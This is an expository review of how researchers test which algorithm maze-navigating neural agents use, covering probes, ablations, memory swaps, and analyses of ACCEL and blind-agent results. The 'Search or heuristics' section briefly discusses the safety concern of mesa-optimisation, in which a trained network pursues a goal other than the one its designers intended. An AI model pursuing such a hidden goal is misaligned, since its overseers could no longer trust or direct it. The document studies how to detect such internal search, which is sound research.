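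The match between network and algorithm must also be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. They even matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a sentence-completion task, with a score of 100%. Most researchers allow only linear matchings, which avoids the problem but assumes that networks store their quantities linearly.

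### What each rule has to keep track of

Each classical rule depends on a different quantity, so changing each one should have a different effect. The last column of this table follows from the rules, not from experiments.

| Rule | What the network must represent | A change, and what the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand wall follower | Whether the left side is open | Change "open" to "blocked" at a left turning: it goes straight on if it can |
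| Pledge | A running total of turns | Change a total of 4 to 0: it leaves the wall |
| Trémaux | Which passages it has used, and how often | Mark an unused passage as used twice: it stays out of that passage |
| Shortest-path search | Distances to the goal, or a route | Make the passage on the right seem the shortest way: it turns right |

Some of these quantities are easy to mistake for others. A researcher who can't tell a total of 0 turns from a total of 4 may have found only the heading, which is the same in both cases, and not Pledge's count. Distance to the goal along the corridors often rises and falls with the straight-line distance, so separating the two requires places that are close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall.

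A wall follower that moves by compass direction also has to store its heading. *AutoLibra* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI agents, includes instructions for such an agent in a maze game. The agent keeps a priority list, initially east, north, west, south, and moves in the first open direction. If that was the first direction on the list, it then rotates the list to south, east, north, west. If it was the third, it rotates the list the other way. This is the right-hand rule for an agent that starts facing north, and the list stores its heading. There are four possible lists, so the agent needs two bits of memory.

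An agent that sees only the walls around it and has no memory would have to treat all places with the same walls alike. A test maze in *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) has 65 states but only 8 distinct observations.

### Clearing one bit of memory

A left-hand follower with a first-person view and separate actions for turning and stepping needs only one bit of memory to record whether it has just turned. Without it, the follower would mistake the passage it came from for a new opening on its left.

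Without this bit, the agent turns left until there is a wall on its left, then steps forward. At a left bend in a corridor, it turns twice and goes back the way it came. Coming up the stem of a T-junction, it turns three times and takes the right arm. At a crossroads, there is never a wall on its left, so it spins forever.

If a trained recurrent policy seems to follow the left-hand rule, we can test this by clearing its memory. If it does follow the rule, clearing its memory after every left turn should make it spin at crossroads. If we clear it after only one left turn, the agent should turn left again and, with that second turn stored in memory, walk back the way it came. Clearing the memory in the middle of a plain corridor should make no difference, because the left side is blocked and the agent steps forward anyway. A policy that relies on a map would lose the map wherever we cleared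 its memory, and should do worse at later junctions.

The prediction follows from the rule, but nobody seems to have tested it on a trained agent. The test could fail with some agents, including those of Dhiman and colleagues, because they receive their previous action as an input, which supplies the missing bit even when the memory is empty. Clearing the memory halfway through a maze might also cause strange behaviour unrelated to the rule, because a network normally has an empty memory only at the start of a run.

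Swapping memories avoids the second problem. If one copy of the agent reaches a crossroads heading north and turns left, and another copy reaches it heading west, both face west and see the same thing. The copy that has just turned should step forward, and the other should turn left. If we swap their memories, along with any record of the previous action, they should swap actions too.

### Reading quantities with probes

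A probe is a small classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's activity. To test whether an agent's network represents "left is open", a researcher runs the agent through many mazes, records the network's activity at each step, and labels each recording by whether the left side was open. They then train the probe on recordings from some of the mazes and test it on the rest. Wijmans and colleagues used a probe to test whether the memory of blind agents contained information about collisions.

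An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe can read from a trained maze solver and what the solver appears to use. The network receives a whole 30 by 30 maze and draws the route, refining two internal states as it goes. It learned from solved examples, so it is not an agent. Probes could tell whether the network's route was valid with 95.7% accuracy from one state and 92.1% from the other. But removing the directions of activity that the probes relied on had no larger effect than removing random directions.

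By itself, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence even that the network contains the information. It should be compared first with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If a network draws a valid route in nine mazes out of ten, a probe that always answers "valid" is right 90% of the time. The second comparison is with a probe trained on an untrained network of the same design. When the input shows the walls, random weights will pass on some of that information, and a probe may be able to read it. Only accuracy above what the probe reaches on the untrained network can be a result of training.

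The probe may also have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in a language task a fixed random label and trained a probe to predict these labels. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For a maze agent, one could give each pattern of nearby walls a random label. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes on six language models seemed to read the colour of an object, but this control exposed all six results as false positives because the probes did at least as well with random labels.

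A probe's accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one. Low selectivity therefore doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task on its own, so it is safer to compare against both random labels and an untrained network.

### Removing and swapping activity

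Ablation means removing part of a network's activity to see what the agent can no longer do. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) used it on 20 recurrent agents trained by reward. Each agent crossed an 8 by 8 grid with a different object on every square, and could move either by choosing a direction or by choosing the object on a neighbouring square. They identified the units whose activity best predicted each kind of choice. Removing the direction units did the most harm when the agents could only choose directions, and removing the object units did the most harm when they could only choose objects. Removing units that predicted neither kind of choice did less harm in both cases.

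This is much better evidence than a single fall in performance, because damage often makes a network worse at everything. However, Lan and colleagues picked the units by how well they predicted the actions, so they may partly have removed the last step before an action rather than the strategy behind it. Still, the direction units also carried more accurate information about where the agent and the goal were, which fits a strategy of heading towards the goal.

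An ablation that has no effect doesn't show that the network ignores the quantity, because the network may hold the same information in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. One should train a new probe after the removal to check whether any of the information is left. The same problem weakens the negative result of Rodrigues and Kang, because their network may still have had the information after they removed the probe's directions.

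Their swaps revealed a difference between the two states that didn't show up in the probes, which had read the validity of the route about equally well from both. Replacing one state with the same state from a different maze cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step on, while replacing the other had little effect until the last step. Still, the drop shows only that the swap disrupted the network's routes. It would be stronger evidence if the network drew the other maze's route after the swap.

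Researchers have also made more specific changes to navigating agents. They have transplanted the memories of blind agents, edited the goal location represented in the network that steers a mouse to cheese, and edited plans in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

Swapping only part of a network's activity can produce the predicted action for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway. The agent would then turn left as predicted, but through a pathway it never uses when it runs undisturbed. Other researchers dispute whether this explains one of the paper's examples.

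The risk is greater when an algorithm chooses which part to swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that swapping a learned part of a language model's state often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. In one model judging film reviews, swapping a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. The effects of the parts roughly add up, so if the whole moves the answer by 1 and the part by 3, the rest must move it by about -2. The excess came largely from training the swap to have as big an effect as possible. A researcher who finds a "left is open" direction this way should compare its effect with that of swapping the whole state at the same place, and shouldn't treat a bigger effect as better evidence.

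### Limiting the memory

Another approach is to find the least memory a policy needs. A wall follower needs only one or two bits, while a map of a 51 by 51 maze takes 2,601 bits at one bit per tile.

Booker and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning to Actively Reduce Memory Requirements for Robot Control Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to cross a 10-metre-wide square arena to the opposite corner. It could cut diagonally between two obstacles or follow the outer wall. With ordinary training, the robot learned the diagonal route in four runs out of five. When the researchers added a penalty for using memory, it followed the wall in all five, and the memory it needed fell from 300 dimensions to at most 4. After the researchers swapped the colours of the obstacles, the wall followers ended closer to the goal, at an average of 21% of the starting distance, compared with 53% for the ordinary policies.

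This shows that a limit on memory can push training towards wall following. But the arena had no branching corridors, so the experiment did not test the left-hand rule at junctions. Training with the penalty also produces a new policy, so we can't use it to learn what an existing policy does.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) analyze an existing policy more directly in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They force the network's memory and observations into a small number of discrete values, then record how it moves from one memory state to the next. A policy that played Pong perfectly needed only 3 memory states and 10 observations, and in some games the policies made no meaningful use of memory.

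In these machines, each memory state determines one action. A left-hand follower that can step, turn left and turn right should therefore need only three states, one per action, because its last action shows whether it has just turned. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) warn in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that reducing the machine to its smallest form can merge states with different meanings, so it is better to start from the full machine.

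### Search or heuristics

Some of the interest in maze-solving networks comes from AI safety. Researchers in that field worry that training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which they call mesa-optimisation, and that this goal might differ from the one its designers intended.

In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to write out the shortest path through a maze. The input was a list of which cells connect. They defined search as explicitly considering possible future steps while choosing the next one, and heuristics as learned shortcuts, such as remembering the solutions to patterns that recur in many mazes.

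Before looking inside the network, the researchers suggested that it might link neighbouring cells, look for bottlenecks, discard dead ends, or follow several paths in parallel. They also thought it fairly plausible that it would learn no systematic search. A network with fewer layers than the route has steps can't cover the whole route by advancing one cell per layer, so it would have to handle several steps at once.

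They planned to test the networks on larger mazes and on mazes with loops and open fields. They expected a network that searches to cope better with these than one that relies on heuristics. But their training mazes were perfect, meaning each had only one route that didn't double back. One reader pointed out that a network could therefore learn to search for a route without learning to find the shortest one. It would then take needlessly long routes in mazes with loops, which the test would wrongly treat as evidence against search.

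According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), later studies found that transformers trained on mazes represent which cells connect, in a form that a linear probe can read. In one of these studies, Spies and colleagues also reported that the representations play a causal role. This is evidence that the network has a map of the maze, but it doesn't yet show that the network searches that map, because a heuristic such as "take the open passage that points towards the goal" also requires this information.

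Others doubt that search and heuristics are separate. *searching for searching for search* points out that one could describe even a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". It adds that a network with a limited number of steps can only approximate a long search with a series of heuristics. Its author tried to define search broadly enough to cover every kind, but found the definition too broad to be useful. The post suggests looking for smaller steps instead, such as generating, comparing and eliminating options. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly expects a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, and compares it to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move.

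A researcher who defines search narrowly, and looks only for candidate routes, would miss other kinds of search. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) note that a network might search over constraints without ever listing complete solutions, as someone planning a long trip starts from the fact that they will need a flight. NicholasKees and janus also suggest a test that doesn't depend on how the search works. A general search should take its target as a separate input, so changing only the target should redirect it.

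Whether a classical rule counts as search can also depend on the definition. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. Dead-end filling doesn't fit this definition, because it never compares two routes, yet in a perfect maze it finds the same route as breadth-first search. But a network that fills dead ends has to represent which cells it has closed off, while one that runs breadth-first search has to represent distances. Researchers can test for either representation by changing it and seeing whether the route changes as predicted.

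## Agents with a first-person view and the left-hand rule

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues write that their agents learned to "approximately follow" the left-hand rule in mazes whose walls form one connected piece. The paper and its appendices don't report how closely the agents matched the rule, including how often their choices at junctions agreed with it, and they include no probe of the network or intervention on it. The paper does report the agents' success rate in large perfect mazes, and we can work out what an exact left-hand follower would have scored there.

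### Training on mazes that evolve

The training method is called ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). A level is one maze with a start and a goal. ACCEL starts with empty rooms and changes them a little at a time, keeping the levels that the agent can learn the most from.

To find those levels, ACCEL estimates the agent's regret, which is the reward the best possible agent would get on a level minus the reward this agent gets. The best possible reward is unknown, so ACCEL uses a substitute. As it moves, the agent predicts how much reward is still to come. Let δₖ be the amount by which step k turns out better than predicted. For a level that lasts T steps, the score is

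(1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ),

where k runs from t to the end of the level, and γλ, about 0.945, makes later surprises count for less. If the agent never solves a level, it learns to expect no reward and gets none, so the score is close to zero. The score is also close to zero if the agent always solves the level as fast as it expects to. High scores go to levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

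Training repeats these steps:

1. One time in five, ACCEL draws a new level and lets the agent play it without learning from it. If the score is high enough, the level goes into a store of up to 4,000 levels.
2. Otherwise, ACCEL picks a high-scoring level from the store and trains the agent on it.
3. After training on a level, ACCEL makes five random edits to it, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning, and ACCEL stores it if the score is high enough.

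Parker-Holder and colleagues updated the network 20,000 times. Each update used 256 steps from each of 32 copies of the agent, so the network learned from about 164 million steps. The agent took 369 million steps in total, because it also played all the levels that ACCEL was only scoring.

The training levels measured 15 by 15 tiles, including a border of wall. The agent saw a square of 7 by 7 tiles, each encoded as three numbers. It stood in the middle of the square's back row, so it could see three tiles to either side and six ahead. According to the documentation of *AMaze*, a later re-implementation of the same environment, the agent also receives its compass heading and moves by turning left, turning right or stepping forward.

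Even with the compass, a left-hand follower needs one bit of memory at a crossroads, because the two situations it might confuse there have the same heading. The policy was recurrent, so it could store that bit.

An agent that reached the goal after t steps received a reward of 1 − t/250, so 50 steps earned 0.8 and 200 steps earned 0.2. An agent that hadn't arrived after 250 steps got nothing. This reward favours short routes, which a wall follower often misses.

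### The test on large perfect mazes

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents on twelve kinds of maze that the agents had not trained on. The ACCEL agents solved 90% of them on average. Agents trained with the next best method, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), solved 71%. PLR also keeps a store of high-scoring levels, but it finds them by drawing random levels and never edits them.

The researchers then tested the same agents, without further training, on perfect mazes of 51 by 51 tiles. They had trained five agents with each method, and they ran each agent for 100 episodes. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of the mazes and PLR's solved 25%, while agents trained with the other methods failed.

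A year earlier, several of the same researchers had reported that another agent solved mazes by "an approximate right-hand rule", again without a measurement. They had trained it with a new version of PLR, introduced in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) and later used as the comparison for ACCEL. Agents trained by that method solved only a quarter of the 51 by 51 mazes in the 2022 test, although the training levels differed slightly between the two studies.

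### What an exact follower would score

A full circuit of a 51 by 51 maze takes 2,496 forward steps if corridors and walls alternate in the usual way. According to the documentation of *AMaze*, sizes in the original environment include a border of wall one tile thick, so a maze of this size has 49 by 49 tiles inside the border. That space exactly fits 25 rows of 25 cells, or 625 cells in all, with one tile between neighbouring cells.

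A follower with the ACCEL agents' actions also spends a step on every quarter-turn. It turns only in the cells, since the one-tile passages between them are straight, and the number of turns depends on the shape of the cell:

| Cell | Visits during a full circuit | Quarter-turns, all visits together |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 2 |
| Straight corridor | 2 | 0 |
| Bend | 2 | 2 |
| T-junction | 3 | 2 |
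| Crossroads | 4 | 4 |

With s straight cells and x crossroads, the circuit therefore takes 2 × (625 − s + x) turns. It takes the most turns when the maze has no straight cells and as many crossroads as possible. A perfect maze has at least two dead ends, plus two more for each crossroads, so a maze with x crossroads has at least 3x + 2 cells. A maze of 625 cells can therefore have at most 207 crossroads, and the circuit takes at most 2 × (625 + 207) = 1,664 turns.

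The full circuit therefore takes at most 2,496 + 1,664 = 4,160 steps, plus perhaps a turn or two at the start. This is well within the limit of over 5,000 steps, so the agents that scored 53% can't all have followed the left-hand rule exactly.

Occasional mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because a wall follower in a perfect maze recovers from them. If the agent goes straight where it should have turned left, it skips a branch that may contain the goal. But the circuit uses every passage in both directions, so the agent is still on the circuit, only further along. If it makes no more mistakes, it comes back to the skipped branch and reaches the goal within one more lap. An agent could make any number of mistakes in its first 800 steps and still have time for a complete lap.

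An agent that fails in many of these mazes must be making mistakes throughout the run or getting stuck, for example by turning on the spot at a crossroads or going back and forth between two dead ends.

Some departures from the left-hand rule would do no harm. A dead end one cell deep ends two tiles from the junction, and a passing agent can see three tiles to the side, so it can tell that the branch is closed and doesn't contain the goal. The exact rule would still send the agent in, which would take four forward steps and several turns. Since the reward is higher for faster runs, a trained agent has good reason to walk past. Someone scoring its turns should therefore count these short dead ends separately, because skipping them would otherwise lower the score of an agent that follows the left wall everywhere else.

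### An average over different agents

The 53% is an average over five separately trained agents. Each agent might solve about half the mazes, or two or three might solve nearly all of them, as exact followers of the left-hand rule would, while the others solve almost none. In the second case, the rule could describe the successful agents well even though it does not describe the group as a whole.

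The results on smaller perfect mazes show that one weak agent can account for nearly all of a group's failures. The ACCEL agents solved 93% of these mazes, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. A second version of ACCEL, which started from random levels instead of empty rooms, solved 88%, with a standard error of 12 points. In both cases the standard error equals the shortfall from 100%. Because no score can exceed 100%, this happens only if one agent is responsible for the whole shortfall. The figures are rounded, so the other agents may have failed some mazes, but they must all have solved at least 95%.

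For the large mazes, the best evidence about individual agents comes from a later study. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, changed how ACCEL chooses its levels. They added a second term to the regret estimate, which measures how badly a learned model predicts the next observation, and gave priority to levels that seemed to help the agent on other levels. They also trained ACCEL again for comparison, using 16 copies of the agent where the original study used 32. They trained ten agents with each method and ran each in 100 episodes:

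| Method | Updates | Solved, 51 by 51 tiles | Solved, 100 by 100 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACED | 10,000 | 27% ± 23% | 10% ± 14% |
| ACCEL, trained again | 20,000 | 20% ± 25% | 12% ± 28% |

ACCEL's success rate on the 51 by 51 mazes fell from 53% in the original study to 20% here. Fewer copies mean less data per update, which may explain part of the drop. But agents vary so much that the average of a group of five or ten can easily be unusually high or low.

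The figures after the ± sign must describe the spread between agents, because they are too large to be standard errors. Ten scores between 0% and 100% with an average of 20% can't have a standard error above about 13 percentage points.

The 12% ± 28% on the largest mazes implies that, even allowing for rounding, one agent solved at least two-thirds of them and the other nine averaged no more than about 6%. As fractions of 1, the ten agents' scores add up to 1.2, and with a spread of 0.28 their squares add up to about 0.85. The square of a score is never more than that score multiplied by the best score, so the best score must be at least 0.85/1.2, or about 0.71. One agent at 92% and nine at 3%, for example, would give almost exactly the reported figures.

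That one agent is the best candidate for a real wall follower in any of these experiments. It trained on levels of 15 by 15 tiles, and its method still worked on mazes with more than forty times the area. Wall following would carry over because it works the same in a perfect maze of any size, but so would other systematic ways of exploring, and the success rate can't distinguish between them. Cho and colleagues compare success rates, training times and the difficulty of the training levels, but they don't examine in the main text how the agents choose their turns.

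Parker-Holder and colleagues also tried mazes of 101 by 101 tiles, where their two versions of ACCEL solved 8% and 7%, and PLR solved 4%. These low scores are weaker evidence against wall following than the 53%, because the paper gives no step limit for the larger mazes. A full circuit takes 9,996 forward steps, plus turns. If the limit was still a little over 5,000, even an exact wall follower would often have run out of steps.

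### Why training might not produce a pure wall follower

The training levels were rooms with scattered blocks rather than perfect mazes, and a wall follower can fail in such rooms. The first block that ACCEL adds to an empty room can go in any of 13 × 13 = 169 places. In 121 of them, the block doesn't touch the border, so it forms an island. If all places are equally likely, the first block has a 72% chance of forming an island.

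The left-hand rule can fail even in an empty room. Suppose an agent walks round the edge with its left hand on the border and leaves the wall only when it sees the goal. It can see its own row and three more towards the middle, so it never sees the central block of 5 by 5 tiles. If the goal were there, the agent would circle forever. This would happen about 15% of the time if the goal is equally likely to be on any tile.

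The ACCEL agents did much better than that on their own training levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agent on levels from the store and found that it could solve almost all of them by the end of training. It had probably learned to leave the wall in open spaces, or to detect when it was going in circles.

A habit of this kind could cause failures in a large perfect maze. An agent that has learned to leave the wall after passing the same sort of place several times would be right to do so beside an island. Long stretches of similar corridor in a perfect maze might trigger the same response, even though the agent never needs to leave the wall there. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by placing the agent in corridors with repeating bends and counting how often it leaves the left wall as the number of bends grows.

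The length of the test is another possible cause. Training episodes lasted at most 250 steps, but those in the 51 by 51 mazes could last about twenty times as long. The network updates its memory at every step, so after several thousand steps the memory may reach values that never occurred in training. The agent could then behave like a wall follower for the first few hundred steps and perform badly later. If so, its mistakes should become more frequent with time, and occasionally clearing its memory in a plain corridor should help. Recording when each mistake happens would distinguish this explanation from the previous one, because repeating bends should also cause mistakes early in a run.

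### Left hand, right hand or another rule

The two remarks are puzzling because random blocks favour neither left nor right, so each newly trained agent should be equally likely to learn the left-hand or the right-hand rule. Under that assumption, the chance that all five ACCEL agents would learn the left-hand rule is 1 in 32. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with their method, and the chance that all ten would learn the right-hand rule is 1 in 1,024.

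Perhaps each remark describes only one agent, or the few that did best. Or something in the code or the network might push all the agents trained with one method towards the same side. Listing every agent's preferred hand would settle this with little work. Each agent needs its own score, because if some are left-handed and others right-handed, averaging their left turns would make the group appear to have no preference.

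Even if an agent's moves match the left-hand rule exactly in perfect mazes, it could be using Trémaux's algorithm and preferring the leftmost passage, since a recurrent policy could in principle remember the passages it has used.

In their appendix, Parker-Holder and colleagues write that exploring every corner of the 101 by 101 maze "requires memorizing the current location at all times". This fits poorly with the left-hand rule, because an agent that follows the left wall visits every corner of a perfect maze without knowing its location. If the agents did need to remember where they were, they were doing something more complicated than wall following. But the comment probably describes how hard the maze looks to a person rather than how the agents work.

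This makes the remark decent evidence that some agents often kept to the left wall. Researchers who had watched their agents would notice that, and it would be odd for them to name a hand if the agents showed no visible preference. But the remark doesn't show that the agents used no other rule, or that this rule made them successful. Parker-Holder and colleagues don't report how an agent turning at random would have done on the 51 by 51 mazes, so we can't say how far above chance the 53% is.

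The missing measurements would not take much work, since the code is public and the ACCEL agents of Cho and colleagues took about 27 hours each to train. One could first score each agent's turns only at junctions where the left passage leads out of view. One could then test the highest-scoring agents in the ring-shaped corridor with a pocket in its inner wall, provided the pocket bends so that the goal stays hidden.

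### First-person agents without a map

An agent without a map does not necessarily follow walls. One evolved program uses a simple reflex rule to cross a labyrinth in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game *Doom*. Govoni and Romanczuk also describe vision-guided agents that navigate without a map.

The exact left-hand rule needs one bit of memory when turning and stepping are separate actions. A pure reflex agent lacks that memory but can still get through many mazes. For example, an agent that always heads for the most distant wall it can see would walk along corridors and round bends. On video, it might look a lot like a wall follower. At a junction, though, it would choose the passage that looked longest, so lengthening one passage would change its turn, while a left-hand follower would still go left.

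In 2018, Dhiman and colleagues compared only how long their agents' first and later trips took, which couldn't separate wall following from random exploration. The ACCEL agents would suit a more detailed version of that test. After an agent has solved a large perfect maze, one could return it to the start, facing the same way, without resetting its memory. An exact left-hand follower would repeat its first route move for move. An agent that had built a map would skip the dead ends it had already explored, and one that turned at random would take a different route each time.

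## Blind agents that follow walls through houses

Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to cross scanned houses without a camera or a sense of touch, and the agents learned to stay close to the walls. The researchers then tested what the agents' memory contained and what it was useful for. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not run such tests on the agents they described as following the left-hand rule.

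### The task and the efficiency measure

The agent is a simulated cylinder 20 centimetres wide. In each episode it starts somewhere in a house and receives a goal as coordinates, for example 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

At every step the network receives the goal's coordinates, the agent's position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. It also receives a distance-to-goal signal that varies only within half a metre of the goal. The simulator calculates the position from the agent's movements without error, so the agent never has to estimate it. The agent can detect a wall only by walking into it, when its position doesn't change as it should after a forward step.

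The policy is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each unit passes two numbers on to the next step, so the memory holds 3,072 numbers. Training took about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned scenes. The agent earned reward for reducing the walking distance to the goal, lost a little for every step, and got a bonus for stopping in the right place. The researchers then tested it on 1,008 episodes in 18 new scenes, with shortest routes of up to 30 metres. They left out episodes in which the agent could walk almost straight to the goal.

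To measure path efficiency, they used SPL, short for "success weighted by path length". This is the average over all episodes of

Sᵢ · dᵢ / max(dᵢ, lᵢ),

where dᵢ is the length of the shortest route in episode i, lᵢ is the length of the route the agent took, and Sᵢ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that walks 16 metres where 10 would do scores 62.5% for that episode. The paper's appendix has "min" in place of "max", which must be a misprint, because it would give practically every successful run 100%.

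Wijmans and colleagues compared the blind agent with a bug rule, which heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. They gave this rule an oracle that told it whether left or right was the better way round. They also quote scores from an earlier study for an agent with a depth camera, which had trained on a larger set of houses. The last column here is the overall efficiency divided by the success rate:

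| Navigator | Reached the goal | Path efficiency | Efficiency in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% | 66.1% |
| Bug rule with an oracle | 100% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% | 88.3% |

At 66% efficiency, the blind agent's successful routes were on average at least one and a half times as long as the shortest ones. By the same calculation, the bug rule's were more than twice as long.

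The agent therefore can't have been following this bug rule, however well it chose between left and right. But an agent doesn't need a map to beat the rule. Unlike the bug rule, an agent trained in hundreds of houses can save distance by learning what houses are usually like, such as how wide corridors are or how soon after a corner it can turn back towards the goal.

The left-hand rule fits even less well, because a house has open floors and islands, such as a table in the middle of a room. The agent has to leave the wall to reach a goal in these places, and it can use the goal's coordinates to decide when. Wijmans and colleagues don't report whether the agent preferred to keep the wall on one side. "Wall following" here means staying close to walls, which is much looser than either hand rule.

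### Why the agents follow walls

Wijmans and colleagues report that the agent spent most of an episode near a wall. They don't give the exact share or compare it with the share of the shortest route that lies near a wall, which could be large in a house with narrow corridors. Their example paths are clearer evidence, because the agent's route stays close to the walls while a shortest-path route through the same house does not.

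The wall following surprised the researchers, since the reward favours short routes. They suggested that the agents do it because a blind agent can find obstacles only by bumping into them and doesn't know the layout of the house.

To test whether the unknown layout mattered, they trained each blind agent in only one house, and repeated this in three houses. The coordinates were now measured from a fixed point in the house rather than from the agent's starting position. These agents memorised the shortest routes, with an efficiency of 99% in training, and did not follow walls. They reached every goal in the house they were trained in but failed to reach any in a new house.

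So blindness alone doesn't produce wall following. The experiment had to change both the number of houses and the coordinates, because even in a familiar house, an agent wouldn't know which room it was in if its coordinates were measured from its starting point.

To test the other explanation, the researchers checked whether the agent could detect collisions. They trained a linear probe to tell from the agent's memory whether its last action had ended in a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time on data it had not trained on. When restricted to ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers, it was still right 96% of the time.

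Wijmans and colleagues compare the probe's 98% accuracy with 50% for random guessing. Always giving the more common answer would be a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't give the collision rate needed to calculate it. Still, an agent that follows walls by touch presumably collides often, so the probe must have picked up real information about collisions.

When plotted together, the ten numbers fall into four groups: forward steps that ended in a collision, forward steps that didn't, and two groups of turns. They record what the agent just did and whether it worked, which is much of what a blind agent needs to follow a wall by touch.

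But the researchers didn't change these numbers while the agent was walking, so we don't know whether its wall following depends on them. One test would be to write the collision pattern into the memory of an agent crossing an open room. If the agent uses the pattern to follow walls, it should turn as though it had hit one.

### How far back the memory reaches

Following a wall by touch requires remembering only the last few moves. To test whether the agent used older information, Wijmans and colleagues limited it to its last k observations. At every step they cleared its memory and replayed those k observations through the network.

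With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. This makes sense, because an agent has to compare its current position with its previous one to notice a collision. Performance kept rising as k increased to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent walks 89 metres on average.

This is good evidence that the agent itself uses information from hundreds of steps ago. But the experiment measures only the age of that information, not the amount, so the agent's long memory doesn't have to be a map. Bug2 may need to remember a single distance for as long as it takes to walk round a large obstacle, and a Pledge walker's count of its turns would be wrong if it forgot the early ones.

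The memory limit may also have hurt the agent's performance because the agent had never trained with one. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained new agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the original agent under the same limit, but even with 256 steps of memory they didn't match an agent with unlimited memory.

The researchers couldn't go beyond 256 steps because the resources needed for training grow in proportion to k. The scores also didn't rise steadily with k, which the researchers attribute to a side effect of the training method. The figure of 1,000 steps is therefore approximate.

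### Giving the memory to a second agent

To test what the memory was good for, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment on chimpanzees from 1973. Emil Menzel had carried a chimpanzee around while showing it where food was hidden. Once free, it took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the route. The version for blind agents goes like this:

1. The first agent walks from the start to the goal with an empty memory, as usual.
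2. The researchers copy its final memory, all 3,072 numbers, into a second blind agent of the same design.
3. The second agent makes the same trip, or walks from the goal back to the start.

The second agent has its own weights and learns by reward to use the memories it receives. The first agent doesn't change during this training, so it can't learn to store information to help the second. All the tests use houses that neither agent trained in. The second agent, which the paper calls a "probe", is a full navigation policy rather than a small classifier.

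The second agent reached an efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, and did about as well as the best agents with cameras. The memory explains only part of this 22-point difference. Second agents scored about 72% when they started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's route.

Part of the rise from 62.9% to 72% comes from leaving out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, since they provide no completed trip to repeat. The first agent's own efficiency on the remaining episodes was 66.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the other 6 points or so. The transplanted memory accounts for the last 13 points and also raised the success rate by 4 points. That is still a large effect, and the comparison with the untrained network shows that it depends on what the first agent learned to store.

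The memory was equally useful on the way back, so it can't be just a list of moves to replay in order. In a further experiment, the second agent received only the transplanted memory and its own previous action, without its position or heading. It often completed trips of up to 5 metres, although it needed additional reward during training for facing the right way. The memory therefore contains usable information about direction and distance.

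Much of the gain came from leaving out detours. The researchers went through 216 of the first agent's routes and marked by hand every stretch that roughly formed a loop. They found at least one such detour in 62% of the routes, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8 metres.

To measure how many of these detours the second agent skipped, they calculated how far the first agent's path strayed from the second's and subtracted how far the second's strayed from the first's. A detour that only the first agent made increases this difference. The difference was 0.52 when the second agent had the transplanted memory, but only 0.21 when it had an empty one.

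Wijmans and colleagues also argue that the memory includes inferences about places the first agent never visited. On trips where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent's path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first's, and 0.55 metres on the way back. They compare these figures with zero, the value for an agent that retraces the path exactly.

This comparison is weak because a second agent with an empty memory would stray from the first agent's path too. The second agent may also have learned that it can usually cut the corner between two points in a room. In that case, it inferred the open floor itself rather than getting it from the memory.

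A record of the route with the loops cut out, which is simpler than a map, could therefore explain most of the gain. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and the agent has one by that definition. They note that neuroscientists define a cognitive map more strictly, because an animal with one can reach a goal from anywhere without being told its starting point.

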